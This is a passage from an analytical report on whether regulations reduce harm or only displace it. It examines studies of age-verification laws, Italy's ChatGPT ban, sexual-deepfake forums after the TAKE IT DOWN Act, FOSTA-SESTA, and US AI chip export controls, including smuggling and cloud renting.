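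The close match on Pornhub may be partly luck. Searches should have fallen further than minutes, because the search data leave out people using VPNs. The studies also cover somewhat different states and weeks. In addition, 87% of Comscore's devices were computers, while Pornhub reports that 92% of its American visits come from mobile devices.

Searches for VPNs are especially hard to interpret. More than half of the three-month rise came in the first month. Someone who installs a VPN has no reason to search for one again, so searches could fall because people lost interest or because they had installed one.

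### Minors, private browsing and harm

Legislators wanted to keep children away from pornography, but every member of Comscore's panel is an adult, so Brown and colleagues tested the laws' effect on children indirectly in two ways. People aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than people aged 25 to 44 (p = 0.045), apparently because they used VPNs more. If teenagers behave like young adults, the laws reduced their viewing less than average. But viewing on computers fell more in homes with children than in homes without (p = 0.026). If children were responsible for that difference, the laws reduced their viewing more than average.

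Neither test isolates minors. Parents could have caused the difference between households, and a 20-year-old with a bank card can buy a VPN more easily than a 13-year-old. Teenagers also find pornography on social media, which the laws mostly don't cover. In one survey that Brown and colleagues cite, 44% of teenagers who sought out pornography viewed it weekly on pornography sites and 38% did so on social media.

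Comscore does not record private browsing, such as Chrome's Incognito mode. Private browsing does not change a user's internet address, so it does not help them get around a block, and Brown and colleagues expect it to hide about as much viewing after a block as before. They found no rise in the use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that advertises privacy, which supports this expectation. But people who started using a VPN may also have become more careful and browsed privately, in which case some of the 10% of viewing time that seems to have stopped continued unrecorded.

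The larger gap is that time spent on pornography sites is not a measure of harm. Adults may watch pornography legally, and the laws were not meant to reduce their viewing. Brown and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether anyone was better off. Half of the time that left the compliant sites moved to others, so if each minute there did twice as much harm as a minute on the compliant sites, there would be no net reduction in harm. Pornhub had removed all its unverified videos after a 2020 newspaper column about child abuse on the site, but neither team examined what viewers found on XVideos and XNXX instead.

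### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train the system. It lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used synthetic control to compare Italy with other EU countries. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points above the counterfactual on a scale of 100. The gap averaged 21 points over the week and closed by its end. The paper also examined Tor, a free network that hides a user's address. Use of its "bridges", unlisted entry points that are harder to block, was about 9% above the counterfactual that week, while use of ordinary entry points hardly changed. These figures are good evidence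 that some Italians tried to get round the ban, but not of how many still reached ChatGPT.

The paper became better known for its claim that the output of Italian software developers fell by about half for two working days. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italian developers with those in Austria and France, using records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The figure covers only "releases", which are finished versions of programs for others to download, by developers who listed an employer or other organisation.

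On an average day, 2.4% of these developers made a release, and the ban lowered that share by an estimated 1.2 percentage points. The sample had about 960 such developers in Italy, so the result rests on roughly 23 missing releases over two days. The 95% confidence interval for the relative fall runs from about 10% to about 90%. Three broader measures of activity showed no significant change.

A year later the same economists replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They raised the number of developers from about 8,000 to over 36,000, added Spain to the comparison, and compared four working days before the ban with four after it. Their new main measure was whether a developer did any productive work on GitHub on a given day. On this measure, the ban had no significant effect overall. Less experienced developers became slightly more productive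 without ChatGPT, and other programmers accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's faulty answers had been slowing novices down. They moved the evidence on VPNs and Tor to an appendix and now call it "tentative".

The question is not settled. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. They found that productivity fell by 6.4% during the ban, and by 15.2% among novices, the group that had seemed to benefit. The longer period does not explain the disagreement with Kreitmeir and Raschky, because the first week of the ban alone gave similar results. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues counted how much each developer did, while Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded only whether a developer did anything. The two studies also used different statistical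 models and comparison countries.

Bonabi and colleagues also looked for displacement, but their two checks are weaker than they suggest. They argue that VPNs did not distort the findings because the results were similar for the first week, when few people would have had a VPN. But VPN searches peaked on the first working day. Their second check was for a switch to GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant that remained available. Productivity fell by 5.2% in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in projects written in other languages. They interpret this as no substitution, but substitution would produce a smaller loss where Copilot worked well, and the samples are too small to tell the difference from chance.

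A four-week ban can show how people react to suddenly losing a tool. Some will wait for it to return, and firms have little time to buy or build a replacement. Few rival chatbots existed in April 2023 (Anthropic did not launch Claude in Europe until May 2024), so Italians had far fewer alternatives than they would now.

The authority had acted to protect personal data, but all three papers measured developers' work or attempts to get round the ban. Italians who reached ChatGPT through a VPN were still giving OpenAI personal information, though they appeared to be in another country. To judge whether the ban reduced that harm or moved it, an evaluator would have needed OpenAI's records of Italian account holders, including those who appeared to be abroad.

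## Sexual deepfakes after the TAKE IT DOWN Act

A sexual deepfake is a fabricated image or video, now usually made with AI, that shows a real person naked or in a sexual act without that person's consent. Researchers can measure this harm more directly than they could with Italy's ChatGPT ban, because people share deepfakes on forums, where the posts can be counted.

Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April 2025, and it became law on 19 May. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish real or fabricated intimate images of people without their consent. It also requires platforms to remove such images on request, but that duty began only a year later.

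MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, closed a week after the House vote. It had opened in 2018, according to CBS News, and its forums let users buy and sell custom videos. NPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) cites research that found 43,000 videos of 3,800 people on the site in November 2023, with more than 1.5 billion views. The site's operators attributed the closure to data loss and the permanent withdrawal of a "critical service provider". Nobody has confirmed that the provider withdrew because of the Act.

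### Ordinary pornography as the comparison

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) treats the vote and the closure as a single event and looks at what happened next on three other forums. One is the anonymous message board 4chan. The paper calls the others Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors.

Anyone in the country could open these forums, so no unaffected state could serve as a comparison. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro instead compared the sections of each forum likely to contain deepfakes with its sections for other genres of pornography. They counted posts for 48 weeks starting in November 2024, including 23 weeks after the vote.

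They used synthetic control, with a mix of ordinary genres as the counterfactual. Suppose a deepfake section received 102, 108 and 122 posts in the three weeks before the vote. One ordinary genre received 80, 100 and 120, and another received 120 every week. An equal mix of the two genres gives 100, 110 and 120, which differs from the deepfake section by 2 posts each week. If the mix gives 125 in each of the next three weeks and the deepfake section receives 145, the estimated effect is 20 extra posts a week.

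A gap of 20 means little if the mix often misses by that much. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro squared the misses, averaged them separately for the periods before and after the vote, and divided the later average by the earlier one. In the example this gives 400 ÷ 4 = 100, so the typical miss is ten times as large after the vote as before it. They then repeated the calculation for each ordinary genre as a placebo test. The placebo ratios show how far a section can drift from its mix for unrelated reasons.

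The p-value is the deepfake section's rank by ratio, divided by the number of sections. If the section has the largest of the 27 ratios, p is 1/27, or 0.037. That is the probability of ranking first if the event had no effect and every section was equally likely to rank first.

4chan had only nine usable comparison boards, so its p-value could not fall below 1/10, however much the number of posts rose. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro still mark the result as significant because they do so for any result that reaches the lowest possible p-value. Under that rule, a board that ranked first out of two would also be marked significant, with a p-value of 0.5.

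| Section | Average weekly gap after the vote | Rank | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Website A, deepfakes: posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes: newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated": posts | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated": newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes": posts | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
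| Website B, "Celebrities": posts | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, "Adult Requests": posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

The gap was about half of average weekly posting in Website A's deepfake section, a third on the 4chan board and a ninth in Website B's AI category. None of the three shows a statistically significant fall.

The 4chan figure counts every post, including replies. Threads on that board average about 12 posts, so 3,294 extra posts would be roughly 280 extra threads. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read the opening posts of 1,000 threads and found that 86% asked for a sexual deepfake, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, co-workers and classmates. That suggests about 240 more requests a week if the share was the same before and after the vote, but they did not report the share separately for the two periods.

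### A rise that began in March

On Website A, posts began to diverge from the mix in mid-March 2025, and the gap was clear by mid-April, before the House voted and while MrDeepfakes was still open.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro reran the analysis with 16 March as the starting date. Britain's Online Safety Act required sites with British users to assess their risk of hosting illegal content by that day. The average gap hardly changed, at 763 posts a week, but the error ratio rose from 79 to 635. They take this as a sign that the result is robust. It also suggests that the break came in March, because the earlier date moves the first weeks of the rise out of the "before" period, and the mix then fits that period much better. A closure in May cannot have caused a rise in March, but users may have been anticipating the American law or reacting to the British one.

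Timing also complicates the results for the other two sites. Posts in Website B's AI category dipped until mid-June, more than a month after MrDeepfakes shut down, and then climbed steeply until mid-July. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April and came back three days before the vote, so the estimate also includes its recovery. The comparison boards were offline too, which removes the part of the recovery that all the boards shared. But people making requests may have returned faster than other users, or with a backlog.

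### Whether the posts came from MrDeepfakes

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that regulatory pressure "primarily displaced activity across platforms". Calculating the share displaced requires figures for both the fall in activity on some platforms and the rise on others, but they never subtract the activity that disappeared with MrDeepfakes.

Their comparison of the sites lists 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes over its lifetime, a total taken from *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024). That is roughly 130 posts a week over seven years, or about 160 if the count stops in November 2023, the date NPR gives for the site's size.

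Website A alone gained 737 posts a week, so even if every post from MrDeepfakes had moved there, it would explain about a fifth of the gain. Dividing the combined gains on all three sites by the 130 weekly posts lost from MrDeepfakes gives a displaced share of about 32, which would mean the closure produced 32 new posts for each one it removed. It is much more likely that most of the rise had another cause.

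The posts are not equivalent, since one on 4chan may be a one-line reply and one on MrDeepfakes a finished video. MrDeepfakes may also have been busier at the end than on average, though it would have needed about five times its average rate to account for Website A's gain. The number of people points the same way. MrDeepfakes had 1,880 contributors in its whole history, while Website A gained about 2,560 newly active ones in 23 weeks beyond what the mix predicts. (The second figure counts anyone who had not posted for two months, so some people may appear twice.)

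Relocated posts therefore can't explain the rise, but viewers who moved might explain some of it. With 1,880 contributors and 1.5 billion views, the site had a large audience that never posted, and some of those viewers may have begun asking for images on 4chan once the archive was gone. That would also be displacement, and measuring it would require viewing figures for all four sites.

### A boom in the tools

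AI image tools were improving quickly throughout the study, and that alone could have caused the gap. The placebo tests can't rule this out, because they compare deepfakes with genres that mostly use ordinary photographs and videos. Better tools for making fakes would put the deepfake section in first place whether or not Congress had acted.

There is good evidence that the tools were spreading. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) examined 4,358 variants of Flux, an image model released in August 2024, on two model-sharing sites. They labelled 1,271 (29%) as deepfake models. Users had downloaded the deepfake models on Civitai, the larger source, more than 700,000 times.

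Website B's results also fit this explanation better than they fit displacement. The "AI-generated" category grew, but it covers anything made with AI tools, including pictures of people who do not exist. "Fakes", for images altered to look like someone else, stayed level, and "Celebrities" fell slightly. More than 95% of the people in MrDeepfakes' videos were celebrity women, so if its users had moved to Website B, those two categories should have grown. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that users may instead have changed how they tag the same material.

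The Act may also have affected the comparison sections. It covers real intimate images as well as fabricated ones, and Website A's other sections include material from paid accounts, some of it possibly shared there without its subjects' consent. If people posting in those sections became more cautious, the mix would fall and the gap would widen even with no increase in deepfakes. This is the spillover bias in Butts's formula.

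Three kinds of data would help to separate the explanations:

- MrDeepfakes' weekly posts and views in its last months would give the size of the fall. Its usernames would show who reappeared elsewhere.
- Website A's threads are mostly about one person each. If content moved there from MrDeepfakes, threads about the 3,800 people depicted on that site should have grown more after 5 May than threads about others.
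- AI pornography of invented people uses the same tools but has no victim for the Act to protect. If it grew as fast as deepfakes did, the tools are the likelier cause.

### The 2018 laws on online sex trafficking

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro see a parallel with an earlier episode in which researchers could measure both the fall and the rise in activity. On 21 March 2018 Congress passed the FOSTA-SESTA package of laws, which exposed websites to legal action for knowingly assisting sex trafficking. Two days later the classified advertising site Craigslist closed its personals section. On 6 April the Justice Department seized Backpage, the largest site for sex advertisements, in a money-laundering case.

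*Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* (Zeng, Smith and Danaher, 2022) used daily counts of advertisements by city for 14 sites, including the two that closed, starting months before the closures. Like the opioid researchers, Zeng, Smith and Danaher compared places by how much they had depended on what disappeared. They measured monthly Craigslist and Backpage advertisements per 100,000 people in 153 cities, then tested whether advertising on the remaining sites grew more where that rate had been higher. Before the closures, growth on the remaining sites was unrelated to that rate.

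Each lost advertisement led to an average of 0.405 new ones elsewhere, but the figure rose steadily and reached 0.73 by the seventh month. More than three quarters of the increase went to sites outside the United States, where the new laws had little force. Some sites also moved abroad, including one that changed its registration from an American address to Paris.

These shares are below 1, as expected when only some of the people who lose a service replace it. The 32 from the deepfake forums therefore looks even less like displacement.

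Zeng and colleagues also looked for changes in harm, since many advertisements were for consensual sex work. They found no significant effect on reported sex trafficking, prostitution arrests, killings of women or rapes, and they call these null results "precisely estimated". That description is reasonable for rape, where the 95% range is from about 4% fewer cases to 8% more. The ranges are wider for trafficking, where their standard error implies anything from about a third fewer cases to over a quarter more, and for killings of women, from about 23% fewer to 20% more. Earlier research they cite found that Craigslist's arrival had reduced such killings by 10 to 17%, so Zeng and colleagues could have missed a reversal of that size. The study gives strong evidence that advertising moved but weak evidence about whether trafficking changed.

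### The tools behind the images

The TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes people who publish deepfakes but does not outlaw "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. San Francisco has sued 16 websites that offer these tools, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*.

Traffic to nudify sites has been steady. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) reports that ten leading sites received over 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. This is some evidence against a boom, but it doesn't count people who run image models on their own computers. One well-known site had 1.98 million visits, more than double its earlier monthly average. If it is one of the ten, it gained about a million visits while the group gained about 400,000, so the other nine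 together lost visits. A court order against any of those nine could look like a success when its users had moved to the market leader.

Investigators have found more than 100 nudify apps in Apple's and Google's app stores. Removing an app cuts its recorded downloads to zero, but the company behind it often has a website that users can switch to, so an evaluator would need to count visits to the site as well as downloads.

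Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues studied how people on 4chan and Reddit obtained these tools between June and November 2025 (*It Takes a Forum*, 2026). Many users knew about the laws and were not worried by them. Civitai had by then adopted a policy against models of real people, which Medeiros and colleagues regard as proof that a host can act effectively. They also found 4chan users exchanging 156 add-on files that adapt an image model to a particular person, covering 141 famous women. Users pass such files through temporary file-sharing services and private messaging apps. Hawkins and colleagues had earlier counted 1,085 deepfake variants of Flux on Civitai alone. The visible exchange on 4chan looks small next to that, but nobody knows how much takes place in private messages.

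Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied 4chan's "Adult Requests" board, while Medeiros and colleagues studied a long-running deepfake thread on another board. That thread drew about 12,000 comments a week, more than all of "Adult Requests". People could have moved between the two boards, in either direction, without changing 4chan's total. In November 2025 the community moved again, to a board whose archive was much harder to collect, and Medeiros and colleagues stopped collecting data.

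Minnesota has gone further than Congress by passing a law against nudification technology itself. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law, and Masnick (2026) argues on the blog Techdirt that it is so broad that it is clearly unconstitutional. If the law survives, researchers could compare the use of these tools in Minnesota and other states, as Brown and colleagues did for pornography sites.

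### Since the removal duty began

The forum study covers only the period before platforms had to remove reported images, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign of takedowns on any of the three sites. The removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026. A platform must delete a reported image and its duplicates within 48 hours or face a penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

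The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the duty. On the first day, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests. That month it also warned 12 nudify sites that they had no process for removal requests, as JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) reports. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), published in September, explains again how to complain but doesn't give the number of complaints.

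Even a published count of complaints would be hard to use. The complaints site opened on the day the duty began, so there is no earlier count to compare it with, and complaints will rise as more victims hear about the site. Records compiled from news reports are also a poor measure of this harm. For example, the OECD's *Notorious AI-Powered Deepfake Porn Site Shuts Down* (2025) lists the closure of MrDeepfakes as an AI incident.

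Criminal enforcement has been more visible. In May 2026 federal prosecutors charged two men with publishing AI deepfake pornography. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, the men had published about 470 albums depicting some 140 women since the Act became law. If the allegations are true, a year of criminal liability had not deterred either of them.

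In June the federal government seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which the U.S. Department of Justice called the first domain seizure under the Act (*United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*). French police arrested a suspected administrator in Nice. In September the Manhattan District Attorney's Office announced another round of seizures, covering sites that depicted 1,200 people (*Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). A federal seizure in October involved mainly stolen real images (U.S. Department of Justice, *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites*, 2026). An evaluator should count stolen images as well, because people who can no longer find fakes may turn to them.

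CFAKE could support a better test than MrDeepfakes did. According to French investigators cited by TechSpot, the site had 300,000 images depicting 14,000 people, 200,000 accounts and 4 million views a month. An evaluator therefore knows roughly how much viewing on the site stopped, and could check whether threads about those 14,000 people grew on other forums after the seizure.

The removal duty should also affect the three forums differently. Website B generally honours removal requests. Website A has no procedure for them and appears to run from Belize. On 4chan, posts disappear within days, often before anyone could process a request. If the duty displaces deepfakes, posts should fall on Website B and rise on Website A after May 2026. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro have released their data and code, so other researchers could extend the series. But the government seized CFAKE only three weeks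 after the duty began, so those researchers would again have to separate a law's effect from the effect of a site's closure.

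## US chip export controls and computing power abroad

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, Washington worries that Chinese companies will use the chips to build leading AI models for military and civilian purposes. Unlike deepfake posts, the harm the United States hopes to prevent can't be counted, because military projects are mostly secret and losing a lead over a rival has no identifiable victims. Evaluators therefore count chips, assuming that a country with less computing power will build weaker models.

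Estimates of computing power usually use the H100-equivalent (H100e), a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's H100. This unit is a better measure of a chip's capacity for training models than for running finished ones. For example, Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which count as only 224,000 H100e. Yet ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the H20 as arguably better than the H100 at answering users' requests.

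The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, has changed them so often that no single date separates "before" from "after". The first controls, in October 2022, covered chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic and data transfer. Nvidia responded with the H800, which matched the H100's arithmetic but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, and Chinese customers bought about 116,000 of them in a year. In October 2023 the US government restricted the H800 too, and Nvidia designed the H20. The government blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips.

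ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated the total computing power available to Chinese firms, giving ranges meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true figure.

| Source | H100e | Range | Basis of the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Chip companies' sales |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Simulation from court cases and news reports |
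| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Makers' shipments |
| Renting abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | Simulation from reported data-centre projects |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

The total is about a seventh of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Corvino made a separate estimate based on the computing power that Chinese models seem to need and also got about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but Corvino describes the method as largely guesswork and says both figures could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

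### Smuggling

Hardly anyone would smuggle a chip they could buy legally, so nearly all chip smuggling is displacement. The timing supports this. Gregory Allen told Congress in 2025 that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, while Chinese firms could still buy the H800, but that industry sources described large operations by early 2024.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Later work builds on this estimate.

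*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, extends the count to the end of 2025 and gives 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimated the trade from both the supply end and the receiving end. The known cases at the supply end total 282,000 H100e, and two of them make up nearly nine tenths of that. In one, federal prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, though the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of it in China. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has established where the other 50,000 are, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China. Firmer cases are much smaller, such as that of Hao Global, where a plea deal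 supports a figure of 1,776 H100s.

Epoch AI then had to guess what fraction of smuggling is detected. It chose 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The median supply-side estimate is 530,000 H100e, which at a 25% detection rate implies about 130,000 H100e in known cases where the chips arrived. With the same known cases, the total would be about 165,000 at an 80% detection rate and 1.3 million at 10%. This guess accounts for most of the published supply-side range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

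At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sold. It assumed that 38 to 150 dealers operated in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Middle values of 75 dealers and 1,600 chips give 120,000 chips. Epoch AI then added an allowance for buyers who don't use a dealer.

The combined range starts at 290,000, above the lower limit of either estimate alone (180,000 and 230,000). Averaging two estimates justifies a narrower range only if their errors are independent, and these two rely partly on the same press investigations. The similar totals from CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI are also weak confirmation, because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI borrowed from CNAS.

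Prosecutions also affect these estimates. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro case became public. If prosecutors bring more cases next year, estimates of this kind will rise even if smuggling does not, unless the modellers also raise their assumed detection rate.

Trade statistics offer a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the Supermicro case's price of roughly $18,000 per H100e, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 180,000 H100e. Some of the gap may come from differences in how the two countries record goods in transit, and the figures cover only one route.

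### Renting

Since November 2023, Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries have also needed a licence to buy these chips, as *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5* (2026) explains. Renting them was different because BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

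Chinese firms used that freedom openly. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a deal in which the technology company Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese provider. Fortune (2025) relays a report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to take the finished models home.

Estimates of how much US computing power China rents through the cloud vary more than estimates of smuggling. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) puts the total between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The lower figure adds up deals that journalists have reported. The upper figure is a ceiling. King started with the 20 million H100e sold, subtracted chips owned by companies that do not rent them out and chips used by American AI labs, and treated the rest as available to Chinese customers.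 King thinks the true figure is probably near 670,000. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their capacity serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

Not all of this is displacement, because Chinese companies with customers abroad would rent some chips there anyway. ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese labs can use distant data centres for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data. That seems wrong, since the engineers with the hard drives had a way round the delay. Moonshot, the Beijing lab behind the Kimi models, also rents computing power for training and prefers overseas providers, according to a Reuters report summarised in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026).

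From the US government's point of view, a rented chip may also do less harm than a smuggled one, because the government can later cut off access.

### Chinese chips and cheaper training

Huawei made more than three quarters of the Chinese-made computing power in ChinaTalk's count. Shipments are fairly well documented, so most of the uncertainty is about how to convert Huawei's chips into H100 equivalents and how well the chips work in practice.

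The number of these chips that exist because of the controls is much harder to estimate. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, from the AI model host Hugging Face, notes that Chinese chip production grew faster as the controls tightened. But the United States had already blacklisted Huawei in 2019, giving the company a reason to develop its own supply, and China's limits on the H20 pushed buyers towards domestic chips after Washington had relaxed its own limits. Other American controls, on chipmaking equipment and memory, restrict Huawei's production. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

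Chinese developers have also learned to train models with less computation. A method that halves the computation needed makes 1,000 chips as useful as 2,000, but counting chips won't reveal this gain. Hugging Face thinks scarcity probably encouraged many of the methods that Chinese labs have published. American labs can use these methods too, so China's models may improve without gaining on America's. Labs can also save computation through distillation, training a model on the answers of a more capable one.

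A strong Chinese model is therefore poor evidence that the controls leaked. It may not even depend on anything its developer did in response to them. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, High-Flyer, the trading firm behind the AI lab DeepSeek, had already bought more than 10,000 A100 chips by mid-2022, months before the first controls.

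### Slowed or sped up

King thinks the controls are working on the whole, because Chinese firms will own less than 5% as much computing power as American ones in 2026. Hugging Face emphasises the substitutes that developed under the controls. Both can be right about the facts and still disagree about the effect, because judging it depends on how many chips Chinese firms would have bought without the controls, which no data can settle.

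The designs used in the earlier cases do not help much here. The controls cover one country, and no mix of other countries resembles China closely enough to serve as a synthetic control. Comparing China with the United States would repeat the error in the example of the three states. Chip supply was limited, so some chips that Nvidia could not sell to China presumably went to American buyers, widening the gap between the two countries by more than China lost.

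An evaluator has to assume how many chips Chinese firms would have bought without the controls, and show how much the result depends on that assumption. Suppose they would have bought a fifth of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide, or 4 million. They legally bought 0.46 million, so the controls reduced legal purchases by 3.54 million. If smugglers replaced 0.66 million, the displaced share is 0.66 ÷ 3.54, or 0.19. The table repeats this calculation for three assumptions about Chinese demand, using Epoch AI's low, middle and high figures for smuggling. The last column adds ChinaTalk's 1.03 million rented H100e to the middle smuggling figure, treating all of it as displaced.

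| Assumed Chinese share of world sales | Fall in legal purchases | 0.29 million smuggled | 0.66 million smuggled | 1.6 million smuggled | 0.66 million smuggled + 1.03 million rented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.54 million | 0.19 | 0.43 | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| 20% | 3.54 million | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| 30% | 5.54 million | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

The displaced share ranges from 0.05 to 1.10. Smuggling and renting together replaced all the computing power the controls took away in the top row, but less than a third of it in the bottom row. Better data on smuggling would narrow the range in each row, but the evaluator would still not know which row to use.

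Adding Chinese-made chips raises the share again. If the controls caused half of that production, the 0.48 in the middle row becomes 0.60. Nvidia had 90% of the Chinese market before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Someone who thinks Chinese firms would have kept buying Nvidia chips will attribute most of Huawei's growth to the controls. Someone who thinks Beijing would have pushed domestic chips anyway will attribute little of it to them, and will also expect lower legal purchases without the controls.

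### Closing the rental route

On 19 November 2026 a new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls to renting computing power. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese parent. Because the rule applies to the chips wherever they are, Washington does not depend on the kind of reciprocity that bank regulators need from one another.

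Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of arithmetic power. An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Tencent's Japanese deal would be about fifty times that. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The rule works as a test of the earlier controls, because closing a route hurts only if people were using it. An evaluator could look for these signs during 2027:

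| What to watch | If renting had replaced much of the lost computing power | If it had replaced little |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese labs' release schedules | Labs that rent abroad fall behind labs with their own chips in China | Both groups keep their usual pace |
| Rental prices in Southeast Asia | They fall relative to prices elsewhere | They follow prices elsewhere |
| Smuggled chips in China | Dealers' prices rise as labs seek replacements | Prices follow their earlier trend |

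Early signs point to the middle column. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power. The price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7%, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour, between the end of October and 24 November, and Asian data centres have begun approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones. But Moonshot's figure comes from unnamed sources and assumes a complete cut-off, which will not happen if BIS grants licences. The rental price could also have fallen because new data centres opened.

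Another lab, Z.AI, missed its November date for a new flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. The rule had barely taken effect, though one source expects it to delay the model further. An evaluator who compared release dates before and after the rule would wrongly attribute the whole delay to it. Comparing labs by how much computing power they rented abroad before November 2026, as the opioid researchers compared states by earlier misuse, would help only if the labs that rented most were not also the ones that distilled most. There are also very few labs to compare.

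The new rule also makes the third row of the table hard to interpret. It requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the government considers unusually likely to pass chips on, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). If the rule works, fewer smuggled chips will reach China and their price there will rise, even if no lab that used to rent computing power is looking for them.

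If little changes in 2027, renting may never have mattered much, or the labs may have moved to providers below the threshold. BIS adds together data centres that operate as a linked whole, so a lab that wanted 100,000 H100e without a licence would need more than 130 separate sites. It could hardly train one large model across those sites, but it could run finished ones. Tang reports that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must now identify their end users, which would help to distinguish the two explanations. But those records begin with the rule, so BIS will have no equivalent count of how much Chinese firms rented before it.

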